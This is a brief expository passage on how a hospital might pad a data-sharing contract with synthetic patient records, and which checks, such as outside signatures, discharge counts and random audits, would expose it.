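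A proof about the proportion of women or the range of stays would not help here, because the hospital can generate records that meet the condition. Signatures from an outside source would help, as would a count of discharges. An audit would almost certainly find the synthetic records, since a random sample of 30 records has a 99.9% chance of including at least one.

Generating records is sometimes legitimate. Hospitals might agree to add synthetic patients with rare diseases so that the model sees enough examples, provided everyone marks them as synthetic. A hospital can claim that generated records count if the contract asks only for "1,000 records", but they clearly don't count if it asks for the records of 1,000 discharged patients.
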